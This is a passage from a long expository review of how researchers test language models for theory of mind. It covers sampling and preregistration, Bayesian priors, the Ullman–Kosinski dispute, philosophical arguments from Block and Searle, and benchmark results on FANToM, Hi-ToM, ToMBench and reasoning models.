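How often to repeat each question depends on the purpose. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compares single answers with the majority verdict from 20, using harmful requests that a small open model might refuse or accept. A single answer agreed with the majority 92.5% of the time, and the researchers recommend collecting at least three. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that estimates of a prompt's failure rate stabilize after roughly 20 to 50 samples. That is enough to tell a common failure from an occasional one but not to rule out a rare one, because even 50 answers without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%.

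Rabanser and colleagues give an example of fuller reporting, measuring reliability as well as accuracy in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They tested the models on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, and also tested the models with five paraphrases of the instructions, simulated technical faults and changes to data formats. Accuracy improved far more than reliability over the period. Most models coped well with the faults and new formats, but many still did worse when the instructions were reworded. The newest models were modestly better at handling rewording. The tasks did not involve false beliefs, but the results make it risky to assume that newer models are unaffected by small changes of wording.

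Rabanser and colleagues also leave safety out of their overall reliability score. They report safety violations separately because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe 1% of the time would look good on average. They add that the required level of reliability depends on whether anyone checks the agent's work. An agent that unpredictably fails one task in ten may be useful to someone who reviews all its work, but unacceptable if nobody does.

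Preregistration deals with selection more directly. Before they see any results, testers publish or lodge a time-stamped plan that specifies the alterations, the answer key, the number of runs and the scoring rule. This protects less than usual with language models, because anyone can first try the test in private on an existing model. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose that researchers fix the whole procedure, define which future models will qualify, and then run the test on the first qualifying model released.

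The researchers tested the idea on two tasks where the effect a dishonest researcher might want to find did not exist. In one, models had to identify which peer reviews AI had written, but all the reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. About 73% of the false effects that a combination produced on one model failed to carry over to the next. In the preregistered trial, six of seven false effects disappeared on the first new model.

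For altered belief stories, this method would suit a claim about language models in general better than a claim about one model. In the peer-review task the true answer never changes, so an effect that vanishes was an artefact. But if a new model passes a story that the old one failed, the old model's failure may have been a fluke, or the new model may be better. To check a claim about davinci-003, a tester would have needed to preregister new stories and run them on davinci-003 itself. The tester would also have to keep the stories private until the test, or developers might include them in the next model's training data.

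Studies should report people's scores next to the models' for every kind of alteration, using the same stories, wording and scoring, because the likelihood ratio depends on the human scores.

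## What to assume before the test

The calculation about failures began with even odds between a general procedure and a shortcut, which Ullman thinks is too generous. When someone claims that a model has spontaneously developed theory of mind, he writes, "we should not place the two possibilities on equal footing", but should start with a strong presumption that it hasn't. He holds this skeptical default even though he thinks silicon could in principle reproduce any human mental ability. He points to existing computer models that infer people's beliefs and goals from their actions, and he would combine those with language models instead of waiting for the ability to emerge from more text.

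### Why Ullman starts from doubt

He reasons that people see faces in clouds and attribute mental states to the wind and to germs, so they may also attribute them to a language model whose behaviour looks purposeful.

The standard example is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. The philosopher Ned Block describes its method in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). The program searched each message for key words, ranked them, and gave a stock response to the highest-ranking one. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. If it found no key word, it could return to an earlier remark that contained "my". Weizenbaum's secretary still asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Shapira and colleagues warn of an "ELIZA effect" in research on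 theory of mind, and give Kosinski's 2023 paper as an example.

Technical knowledge may not do much to prevent anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to technology. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) describes it as automatic and unconscious even in experts. For *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (Stone, 2025), 529 people rated the mental capacities of ChatGPT and other entities. They rated ChatGPT's capacity for thinking above that of infants, animals and robots but below that of adults, and its capacity for experience below that of everything except robots. It made no difference whether they read a news story that described ChatGPT as a computer or one that described it in human terms. The ratings show that people readily attribute thinking to a chatbot, but not that they are wrong to do so, since ChatGPT can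 do many things that an infant can't.

A bias in observers is a reason to distrust their impressions, but it is little evidence for or against models having theory of mind. It also had little chance to affect Kosinski's scores, because a program did most of the grading. It is more likely to affect the interpretation of those scores, when someone reads a list of correct answers and concludes that the model keeps track of beliefs.

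The record of earlier systems is a better reason to start with a low estimate. Both davinci-003 and the networks that Nematzadeh and colleagues trained did well on a simple version of the test, then failed a modified one. Someone who had followed these cases would reasonably expect the next high score to have a similar explanation. But this reason weakens as newer models pass tests that the older ones failed, whereas the human tendency to see minds everywhere stays the same.

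### The default and the null hypothesis

Ullman's default, which he calls a "zero-hypothesis", differs from the null hypothesis of a statistical test despite the similar name. A null hypothesis is a claim precise enough to predict the data, for example that a model is guessing between two answers. The tester calculates how likely the results would be if the claim were true, and rejects the claim if that probability is very low. A model that guessed would get all 20 two-choice questions right about once in a million attempts, so a perfect score is enough to reject guessing.

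The same score doesn't weaken the skeptical default, because a model that repeats the label could also get all 20 right. The hypothesis that a model lacks theory of mind doesn't predict any particular score, because it covers guessing, repeating labels and any number of subtler rules. A tester can only reject these one at a time.

Kosinski objects that no study can prove the null hypothesis. That doesn't refute the default assumption that a model lacks theory of mind, because studies aren't meant to establish a starting assumption. But he is right that skeptics could easily mistake this assumption for a finding. If they run a small test and get an unclear result, they still have only the assumption they started with.

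### How much evidence overcomes the default

In Bayesian terms, the default is a low prior. A prior is the probability someone gives a hypothesis before seeing the results. A 10% prior that a model has a general procedure for working out beliefs equals odds of 1 to 9. The table is based on the same invented figures as before, in which a general procedure passes 95% of altered stories and a shortcut passes 10%. Each pass on an altered story therefore multiplies the odds in favor of a general procedure by 9.5.

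| Prior | After 100 standard passes | After one altered pass | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 51% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 1% | 9% | 48% | 90% |

Someone who starts out 10% confident that a model uses a general procedure would be about 91% confident after it passes two altered stories. That is roughly one more story than someone starting at 50% would need to reach similar confidence. Someone starting at 1% would reach 90% after three passes, but no number of passes would change the mind of someone starting at zero.

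The starting point matters more when the results are mixed. After two passes on altered tasks and one failure, someone who started at 50% would be at 83%, and someone who started at 10% would be at 36%. They could reasonably disagree about whether the model probably has the ability.

The results have to be independent, so two stories about phone calls count for little more than one. The 10% is also an assumption about which shortcuts a model might have, and much of the disagreement is about that number.

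### Kosinski's dilemma

The 2023 results seemed to leave researchers with an awkward choice. As Ullman paraphrases Kosinski, they must either accept the standard tests as valid and concede that models now have theory of mind, or deny that models have it and seriously re-examine the tests, perhaps even abandon them. Ullman says Kosinski takes the first option.

Ullman first answers that the choice hasn't arisen, because davinci-003 failed once he changed the stories. He expects that this answer will eventually no longer apply, since a later model may well pass both the standard and the altered stories. Even then, he argues, someone could accept the tests for children and doubt the model, because the dilemma holds only if a test is valid either for everyone or for no one. Psychologists already know a good deal about children before giving them the Sally-Anne test. Children have had orders of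 magnitude less language input than a model, and there is reason to think their minds are structured differently.

Independent evidence supports using the tests with children. According to the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), a large body of research links children's scores to other milestones in their social development, whereas a model's scores may not correlate with real social ability at all. Part of the disagreement could be tested by checking whether models that score higher on false-belief stories also deal better with people's beliefs in conversation. If they do, the tests would have some of the same support for models as for children.

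*Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* treats a model's success as information about people. Researchers can use a model trained only on text to measure how well patterns in language predict people's answers to a false-belief story. If the patterns predict those answers completely, exposure to language might be enough to produce theory of mind in humans. If what the character saw still affects people's answers after accounting for those patterns, people probably rely on something else as well. In the experiment by Trott and colleagues, what the character had seen affected people's answers more than those of any of the 41 models. Researchers can learn from this comparison without settling whether the model has theory of mind.

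### Block's argument about process

Ullman supports his solution with Block's paper. If a recorded voice tells you to have a nice day whenever a sensor detects someone passing, you can ignore it without being rude. It would be rude to ignore a person who said the same words and meant them, because how the words were produced matters.

Block was arguing against the view, inspired by the Turing test, that being intelligent means being able to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation short enough to fit into the test. At each turn it finds a stored conversation that begins with the words exchanged so far, and gives the next line. Nobody could build it, because the list would be far too long, but Block only needed it to be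 conceivable. The machine would answer as sensibly as a person, but whoever wrote the list would have done all the thinking. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it, a view he called psychologism.

Block's conclusion is stronger than Ullman needs. Block's two systems would behave alike in every possible conversation within the limit. A language model has answered questions about only a finite set of stories, and its process matters in practice because a shortcut and a general procedure that agree on those stories will disagree on others. Someone could reject Block's conclusion and still accept this reason for doubting a model that passes.

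Block also didn't require intelligence to come from a human process. He imagined Martians whose conversation, journals and films are as good as ours but whose psychology works quite differently, and wrote that it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they are intelligent. His argument therefore rules out a giant lookup table, but not every system that works differently from people. Ullman's point that children are structured differently from models is a reason to interpret their scores differently, but on Block's view the difference alone wouldn't show that a model lacks the ability.

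### Matching behaviour and matching computations

The robot that reaches for its forehead whenever it detects a red dot raises the same dilemma. Its engineer could claim that either the robot recognises itself or the mirror test is worthless for children. Hu and colleagues reject both options and use the example to distinguish two standards for having theory of mind.

People infer a mental state *M* from someone's action *A* by a process *f*. A language model given *A* arrives at *M*′ by its own process, *f*′. Behaviour matching requires *M*′ to be the same as *M*. Computation matching requires *f*′ to be the same kind of process as *f*. A stricter version also requires *f* to be like a theory, meaning that people have a working model of how beliefs and desires cause actions and use it to reason backwards from the action to the belief.

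Hu and colleagues think this explains why studies seem to conflict. Researchers who report success mostly show that models give the same answers as people, while those who report failure use altered stories to argue that models reach their answers differently from people, so both could be right. Hu and colleagues prefer computation matching because nobody could list every behaviour that theory of mind makes possible, just as nobody could list every multiplication problem.

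But this reconciliation works only if behaviour matching means matching people on the standard tests. When people pass the phone-call story and GPT-4 fails it, their behaviour differs, so the failure counts against the model on both standards. Oddly, a model can also fail to match people by answering correctly, because people get some altered stories wrong, such as the one about the cat in the transparent box.

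The difficulty with computation matching is that psychologists don't agree on what *f* is. Hu and colleagues mention two alternatives to the theory-like account. People may simulate what they would decide in the other person's place, or they may infer a mental state directly from visible features. Until someone settles this, a tester can't say exactly what a model would have to match.

One way around the problem is to test for features that any theory of mind should have. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) looked for a coherent and consistent model of how mental states cause behaviour, one that applies across domains, whether or not it resembles the human one. They didn't find it in GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Block's machine would not meet their standard, but his Martians still could.

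In *Artificial theory of mind in large language models*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) use a new term, "artificial theory of mind", for an ability that resembles the human one in performance but differs in its internal process. They distinguish the two by comparing what underlies each ability and how it develops. The term is convenient, but it doesn't help a skeptic distinguish a sound but unfamiliar method from a large collection of shortcuts, because it would apply equally to both.

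### The case for judging by behaviour

Kosinski appeals to Alan Turing and Daniel Dennett, who argued that the only way to find out whether another person, an animal or a computer thinks is to observe what they do. People credit their colleagues with thoughts without inspecting anyone's brain, which Turing called a "polite convention that everyone thinks". Kosinski considers the distinction between having theory of mind and behaving as if one had it largely meaningless for practical purposes, since a machine that can anticipate people's behaviour can advise or deceive them either way.

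The convention depends on more than behaviour. People extend it to one another after a few minutes of sensible conversation, partly because they know they have similar brains and upbringings. They have no such knowledge about a new language model, so they need to observe much more of its behaviour before drawing the same conclusion.

Kosinski also answers the philosopher John Searle's argument against machine understanding. Searle imagined an English speaker in a room who follows written instructions for replying to messages in Chinese. The replies are good, but the person understands no Chinese, and Searle concluded that a computer, which also only follows instructions, understands nothing. Kosinski accepts that there is no understanding in the room but thinks the person in it corresponds to a single neuron. He argues that if every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain were replaced with a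 tiny room whose operator reproduced that neuron's behaviour perfectly, the replica should understand Chinese as well as the original brain did, though none of the operators would.

He then imagines building up from a single room to a network that produces fluent language, and then to the complete replica. Theory of mind must appear somewhere along the way, and he leaves readers to decide whether current models have reached that point.

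This is a good reply to the claim that a model can't have theory of mind because it is made of simple mechanical steps. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) similarly object to calling models "just next-token predictors" without further justification. Developers trained the model to predict the next token, but the label doesn't explain how the model does it.

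The thought experiment doesn't show that theory of mind appears when a network starts passing false-belief tasks, and Kosinski doesn't claim that it does. He says it would be preposterous to credit a single neuron-like room with mental capacities "even if it could tackle ToM tasks". He therefore accepts the principle behind Ullman's way out, that passing the test isn't enough if the wrong kind of thing passes it. They disagree about which kind of thing a language model is. Kosinski thinks the networks resemble a brain more than a list of rules, while Ullman thinks they were trained on so much text that they may pass the tests without reasoning about anyone.

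### Bias in the other direction

Observers can also be too reluctant to recognise an ability. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define anthropocentric bias as holding models to human standards without justification and refusing to consider that a model might be competent in its own way. They complain that researchers readily point out when a model has succeeded without competence but seldom ask whether a model that failed was competent anyway.

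Researchers can easily neglect a test's auxiliary demands. One group reported that people outperformed language models on deeply nested sentences, in which a verb has to agree with a noun much earlier in the sentence. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback that the models had not. When another researcher put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

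Millière and Rathkopf also discuss the possibility that a network may contain both a shortcut and a general method. Small networks trained on a form of addition can develop a general method while they still hold memorised answers, which interfere until further training removes them. If the same can happen with belief stories, a model might fail the phone-call story because a habit learned from Sally-Anne stories overrode a general method. A failure would then be weaker evidence that the model lacks the method, though it would still show that the model doesn't use it reliably.

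They also criticise "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model can't really be competent if it solves a problem differently from people. They argue that a network that had learned a general but unfamiliar way to add would be able to add, but one that looked up memorised sums would not. They therefore agree with Ullman about lookup tables. They disagree with computation matching, because they want researchers to use human abilities as a guide to what to look for, not as a requirement for models.

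The skeptical default could itself be an anthropocentric bias. Millière and Rathkopf warn against fighting one bias by entrenching another, and quote the philosopher Elliott Sober's remark that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism". That is sound advice about how to test, but researchers still have to choose a prior before they begin. A prior of 50% is also a choice, and the history of the tests doesn't obviously favour it. A prior of 10% seems compatible with Sober's advice if two well-chosen stories can overturn it, but it becomes a bias if the person who holds it refuses to say what would change their mind.

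### The same argument about animals

Sober was writing about animals, and psychologists have had this argument about them for more than a century. Morgan's canon, named after the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan, is the rule that researchers should explain an animal's behaviour by a "lower" mental faculty instead of a "higher" one wherever they can. Applied to language models, it means that researchers shouldn't credit a model with an understanding of belief if repeating the label would explain its answers, which is very close to the skeptical default.

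Pang and colleagues raise the parallel in their letter about Kosinski's study and concede that the canon may lack justification. A simpler explanation isn't automatically more likely, and it is far from clear that a huge table of remembered patterns is simpler than a compact method for working out beliefs. But they also see a problem in "association-blindness", the failure to consider whether learned associations could produce the behaviour. Simple electronic circuits can learn associations, so the possibility is always worth checking.

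They would like researchers to study models the way others have studied animals and children, ruling out alternative explanations one by one and building a case from several kinds of evidence rather than a few isolated passes. They cite Dennett's commentary on Premack and Woodruff's chimpanzee in support, so both sides of the dispute cite Dennett. The two uses are compatible, since a person can believe both that behaviour is the only evidence and that a lot of it is needed.

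The letter is more specific than most skeptical arguments about which results would count. If a model attributes a false belief to someone looking at a transparent container, Pang and colleagues would take that as a sign that developers had trained it on theory-of-mind tasks. But adults with no training on the test made the same mistake about the cat in the transparent box. Pang and colleagues also propose looking at older models. If these improved greatly without any tuning, they would conclude that patterns in the training data can account for success. When examples in a prompt raise a model's score on nested sentences, Millière and Rathkopf conclude the opposite, that the model already had the competence. Each side can claim such an improvement as support, so it does little to decide between them.

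The letter ends by calling it premature, rather than mistaken, to attribute theory of mind to language models. Kosinski does not appear to have published a reply.

### What would change a skeptic's mind

Ullman does not name a result that would persuade him. He argues that someone could in principle keep doubting a model that passed the classic tests and various alterations of them, and he declined to provide a story generator that models might train on. Each point is reasonable, but together they suggest a skeptic who could attribute any success to training.

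Using the same figures, suppose a skeptic with a prior of 10% decides, after a model has passed two altered stories, that training on similar stories would have let a shortcut pass each one 90% of the time instead of 10%. The two passes then raise the probability of a general procedure from 10% to only 11%, instead of 91%. The revised estimate, rather than the prior, makes the passes nearly worthless as evidence. A skeptic who makes the same revision after every success will never change their mind.

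If a shortcut fails 10% of altered stories and a general procedure fails 5%, a single failure shifts the odds towards the shortcut by a factor of 2. The factor would be 18 if the shortcut failed 90% of the stories. So a skeptic who thinks training can explain almost any pass can't also treat a single failure as decisive.

"It learned that in training" is also too general to be a rival explanation. A similar problem came up in a dispute over whether GPT-4o shows something like cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that leads people to adjust their attitudes to fit their actions. Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, point out that any effect in a language model can be explained by its context window, the text available to it when it answers. They therefore call the context window "a fact, not a rival hypothesis",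 and say the disagreement is about why that text has the effect it does. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al*, deny that they anthropomorphised the model and say they claimed only that it mimics human dissonance.

Everything a language model can do comes from its training, including a general procedure for working out beliefs if it has one, so being trained doesn't rule one out. *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025), a skeptical paper, says that general rebuttals "sell the story a bit short", because developers didn't design these models for such tasks and some aspects of theory of mind can emerge from learning language in humans too. To offer a real alternative to a general procedure, skeptics have to make the narrower claim that the model learned patterns from a particular kind of story. This claim predicts that the model will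 fail on stories that don't follow those patterns, which could turn out to be wrong.

To make the prediction fair, the skeptic has to commit to it before the test, including an estimate of how often a shortcut would pass. Hu and colleagues recommend models whose parameters are openly available and therefore fixed, because developers can quietly update a commercial model after someone publishes its failures. If researchers then write stories with a new structure, keep them private and confirm that people pass, a model that also passes can't have learned those particular answers. Hu and colleagues also recommend the AGENT benchmark, which uses a related design. A model might learn from scenes where a character saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of going around a pit, then face a scene where the shortest way is through a hole in a barrier. Evidence about a model's internal processes could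 also count.

Some skeptics would not be moved by any of this, because they argue that models lack theory of mind rather than assuming it. Tiehen argues in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* that theory of mind is a causal theory of how mental states produce behaviour, and that language models can't have it because they can't learn causal relations. If the premises are true, a high score on false-belief stories must have some other explanation. But a test like the one by Muchovej and colleagues could produce evidence against the premise that models can't learn causal relations.

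Believers can protect their view in the same way. Kosinski attributes a failure on transparent containers to a poor grasp of transparency, and a determined believer could find an auxiliary demand in every altered story. Like the skeptic, anyone who thinks davinci-003 failed because it didn't understand transparent plastic should say beforehand how it would do on a story without plastic, such as the one in which Mark phones John.

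## Harder belief tests and models that reason before answering

A prediction made before a test is worth little if the model has already learned from the test, which is now likely for the classic stories. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of models that act as agents, notes that false-belief stories such as the one about Maxi's chocolate are widespread on the internet with the right answers, so most training datasets probably include them. Researchers have therefore written longer and more complicated tests. Developers have also released reasoning models, but studies disagree about how much writing out intermediate steps helps with questions about beliefs.

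### Why a published test wears out

Contamination usually happens between one model and the next. Researchers publish a set of stories, and a developer then trains its next model on newly collected internet text that includes the stories and their answers. The new model scores higher than the old one even if it is no better at working out beliefs.

Hu and colleagues use the term "training away" for a developer updating a model on stories that the same model has failed. Their multiplication machine, which stores each answer it missed, is an analogy for this. New stories remedy ordinary contamination but not training away, because anyone who tests a commercial model has to send the stories to the company that runs it. Hu and colleagues present training away as a risk and don't document a case involving belief stories. But the risk makes a commercial model's success on Ullman's original eight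 stories hard to interpret now.

A new story can also be easy for reasons unrelated to any test. Suppose Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. Hu and colleagues point out that a model could correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen because forks are usually in kitchens. Kosinski's reversed stories guard against this, since a model that relies on where forks usually are will fail when the fork starts in the bedroom.

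Ullman kept his generator of altered stories private to avoid contamination. Publishing it would have let other researchers measure how often models fail, but it would also have given developers thousands of solved examples.

### FANToM: conversations that people leave and rejoin

FANToM, a test from 2023, uses missed conversation instead of moved objects. One person leaves a conversation, the others keep talking, and the person who left may come back later. Suppose Linda steps out while her friends discuss a dog's breed. The model has to say what Linda believes about the dog, who could answer a question about its breed, and who knows what the friends said. All the answers depend on Linda's absence, so a model that keeps track of it should get every question right. Instead, models often answered one question correctly and missed another.

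FANToM's strictest score, like Kosinski's, therefore gives credit only when a model answers all the linked questions correctly. The first models did badly, and Hu and colleagues note that extra training and step-by-step prompting did not solve the problem. De Haan and colleagues reprint later scores that Kim and colleagues collected in 2025. On this measure, GPT-4o got 11.1%, Llama 3.3 got 0%, and two reasoning models, o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, got 44.4% and 37.9%.

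The newest scores are much higher, but they count each question separately. *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent models on 324 of FANToM's belief questions. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, GPT-5.4 answered 88% correctly, Gemini 3 Flash 83%, Qwen3.5 81% and Gemma 4 69%. These figures can't be compared with GPT-4o's 11.1%. If errors were independent, a model that answered 88% of questions correctly would get every question right in 46% of conversations with six linked questions, and in 28% of those with ten. GPT-5.4 has probably improved a good deal on GPT-4o, but these numbers don't show by how much.

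### Hi-ToM: beliefs up to the fourth order

Hi-ToM, also from 2023, adds layers of belief. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes one of its stories. Five people enter a bathroom where a green pepper is in a blue suitcase. Sophia moves the pepper to a blue bottle and leaves. Jacob waits a minute and leaves. Lily moves the pepper to a green pantry and leaves, Lucas waits and leaves, and Alexander puts it back in the suitcase. The model chooses from 15 places, so random guessing would be right about 7% of the time.

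The easiest question is "Where is the pepper really?" A fourth-order question could be "Where does Alexander think Lucas thinks Lily thinks Jacob thinks the pepper is?" The answer is the blue bottle, because Jacob left before Lily moved the pepper and the other three saw him leave.

In a story like this, more layers of belief don't necessarily make the question harder. Everyone sees everything until they leave, so the answer is always where the pepper was when the first of the named people left. A model could follow that rule without representing four layers of belief. Other Hi-ToM stories are harder to solve this way because the characters also talk to one another, publicly or privately, and may lie.

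Lei and colleagues used 80 questions of each order. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with step-by-step prompting.

| Model | Facts | First order | Second | Third | Fourth | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 89 | 60 | 69 | 71 | 78 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 100 | 93 | 85 | 84 | 92 |
| Qwen3.5 | 100 | 95 | 89 | 84 | 85 | 91 |
| Gemma 4 | 100 | 94 | 65 | 63 | 59 | 76 |

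Early studies of such questions found that scores fell as the order rose. Here, most of the drop occurs by the second order. GPT-5.4 did somewhat better on fourth-order questions than on second-order ones, but with only 80 questions, the difference could be due to chance.

Lei and colleagues then had the models work in stages, first turning each sentence into simple facts about who is in the room and where the object is. To work out where Alexander thinks Jacob thinks the pepper is, the model removes whatever Alexander could not have observed and carries his last known facts forward. From this version of events, it then removes whatever Jacob could not have observed. This leaves only one location, so the nested question becomes a simple question about where the pepper is. With this method, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 answered all 400 questions correctly, and the other two models each answered at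 least 98.5% correctly.

So these models can carry out every step that a fourth-order question requires, but they don't reliably organise the steps themselves. The perfect scores depended on both the model and the method, since the researchers supplied the procedure and the rules about who can observe what. GPT-5.4 also used about 6,600 tokens per question with the method and only 600 without it, so its 78% without the method may partly reflect how little it wrote. On FANToM, the method raised its score to 97.5%. In some of the models' remaining mistakes there, a model treated someone who arrived near the end of a discussion as if they had heard all of it.

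### ExploreToM: stories selected because a model fails

ExploreToM is similar to the generator that Ullman kept private. According to *OSCToM* (2026), which presents a related generator trained by reinforcement learning, ExploreToM builds stories in a small formal language of actions that control who has access to which information. The program tracks who has seen and heard what, so it can work out the right answer to any question about belief.

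ExploreToM chooses the actions in each story by A* search, a standard method for exploring a very large number of possibilities. At each step, the search extends the most promising unfinished story, judged by its results so far and an estimate of what is still to come. A promising story is one likely to make the rules of thumb that a particular model relies on fail. The search found stories on which Llama-3-70B did far worse than on earlier tests.

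The average score on such stories depends on how they were selected. Suppose a program writes 1,000 stories and a model fails 100 of them, 60 because of a real gap and 40 through random slips. Researchers keep only those 100 as their test, so the model's score is 0% by construction. If they run the test again, the model will still fail the 60 stories but pass nearly all of the other 40. Its score will rise to almost 40% although the model has not changed. Another model that also fails 10% of stories, but whose failures are unrelated to the first model's, would score about 90%.

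Bowman's warning about test sets built from one model's errors therefore applies here too. Such a set is more useful as a source of hypotheses that researchers can then check on new, unselected stories. One hypothesis might be that a model has trouble with characters who overhear a private message.

### Tests of other mental states

ToMBench covers desires, emotions, intentions, knowledge and non-literal speech as well as beliefs. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026), people scored 85.4% on it and GPT-4 scored about ten points lower. Gong and colleagues report an average of 81.8% for o3, a reasoning model from 2025, with scores ranging from 92% on questions about beliefs to 62% on questions about knowledge.

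Some of the answers are debatable, which may be one reason why people don't score higher. In one story, a manager who has always supported Zhang Wei looks through his review form, sees him walk past the office and nods. The expected answer is that the manager wants to tell him he is getting a high evaluation. One of the answers marked wrong is that the manager is greeting him. Choosing the greeting doesn't show that a model can't understand intentions.

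ToMATO builds its answer key from characters' private thoughts. Two language models play the characters in a conversation, and before each remark the speaker writes a thought that completes a phrase such as "I feel" or "I believe". The other speaker can't see these thoughts, and the model taking the test has to infer them from the conversation. This avoids the familiar plots about moved objects, but the answer key is reliable only to the extent that the role-playing models' remarks match the thoughts they wrote.

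Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, extend ToMATO's method to beliefs that change. In one conversation, Alex assumes that a restaurant takes same-day bookings and then learns that it requires 24 hours' notice. The questions ask what Alex believes now, what he believed before, and when he changed his mind. Six models scored between 36% and 63% overall, compared with 25% for guessing. They were much better at giving the current belief than the earlier one. The best of the six was Llama 3.3, so the result may not apply to newer models. A language model also checked the questions, and people did not take the test.

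### What thinking first changed in the altered stories

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, many of them in mathematics and programming. The model writes out a chain of steps, and training strengthens the chains that end in the right answer. De Haan and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini to see how this training affects performance on belief questions. Claude was the only model whose thinking they could switch off, so they tested it with thinking on and off.

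On standard first- and second-order Sally-Anne stories, every model got full marks except Grok-3-mini, which once mixed up what two characters knew. The researchers then applied Ullman's changes to new material. In one story, Jake finds a see-through shoebox labeled "nike shoes" that contains toys. In another, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and someone moves it onto a suitcase. They report scores for seven of the eight changes, with two questions for each change. A model earned full marks for a right answer with sound reasoning, and half marks if its reasoning came close or if it corrected itself when asked to explain.

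| Model | Full marks | Half marks | No marks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, thinking on | 10 | 0 | 4 | 71% |
| GPT-5 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 64% |
| Grok-3-mini | 8 | 2 | 4 | 64% |
| Claude, thinking off | 4 | 6 | 4 | 50% |

Reasoning before answering raised all six of Claude's half marks to full marks but did not change its four zeros, which were on the transparent-container and "on" versions of the transfer story.

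One of the half marks was for a story in which Jake puts toys in a shoebox, closes it, writes a label himself and then reads "nike shoes". With thinking off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes because the label "would override his memory". When the researchers asked why, it withdrew this answer and explained that Jake had just put the toys there himself. A model that thinks first has a chance to make the same correction before it answers.

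De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning before answering makes models more robust but does not give them a new kind of reasoning about minds. They build on work by Yue and colleagues, who found that training a model to reason this way helps it reach solutions more quickly, but that the original model could already find those solutions given enough attempts. On this view, the failures Ullman found showed that odd prompts could easily make a model fail, not that it lacked the ability to reason about minds.

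Claude's scores fit that reading well, but they come from 14 answers and one new story for each change. As de Haan and colleagues acknowledge, Claude with thinking off is also not the same as the model before reinforcement learning. A direct test would give that earlier model each story many times and check whether it ever answered correctly. Some of the lost marks also reflect the wording. For example, GPT-5 got a zero on a question about which way Jake, who can't read, will turn at a road sign, but the story gives him no reason to go either way.

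The scores Kim and colleagues collected offer some further support. On BigToM, a test of short AI-written stories, GPT-4o scored 98.0% and o1-preview 98.3%. On FANToM, where one wrong answer loses the credit for a whole set of questions, they scored 11.1% and 44.4%. A modest gain in consistency would produce this pattern. But reasoning isn't enough, because o3-mini scored at most 1.9% on the same FANToM measure and QwQ, another reasoning model, scored 0%.

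Results were weaker on a reworded version of the ToMi stories. GPT-4o answered 38.5% of the false-belief questions and 80.5% of the true-belief ones correctly, while o1-preview scored 100% and 36%. o1-preview's average was higher, but it had largely replaced errors about false beliefs with errors about true ones. Children between about four and eight also often do badly when the character knows the truth. A model that has learned to expect false beliefs would make these errors. In the "on" story, Claude's summary of its reasoning likewise described the plot as "a classic false belief task" before Claude gave the wrong answer. De Haan and colleagues doubt that recognising the test explains the models' success in general, because the models also improved on other kinds of task. It could still explain particular mistakes.

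### When reasoning models did worse

Gong and colleagues compared five reasoning models with related models that answer directly. Qwen3 can work in either mode, so its two versions share the same parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Hi-ToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (direct) | 60.7 | 82.2 | 79.7 |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 54.7 | 79.2 | 80.3 |
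| o3 (reasoning) | 74.7 | 81.7 | 81.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (direct) | 69.4 | 78.2 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 54.9 | 74.9 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B (direct) | 55.8 | 70.5 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 48.1 | 64.8 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B (direct) | 58.6 | 73.2 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 68.0 | 71.4 | 77.5 |

In every pairing, the reasoning model did better on ToMBench and worse on ToMATO. Results on Hi-ToM were mixed. The largest gap was between the two DeepSeek models, and it grew with the order of the question. On fourth-order questions, V3 scored 60.8% and R1 scored 19.6%.

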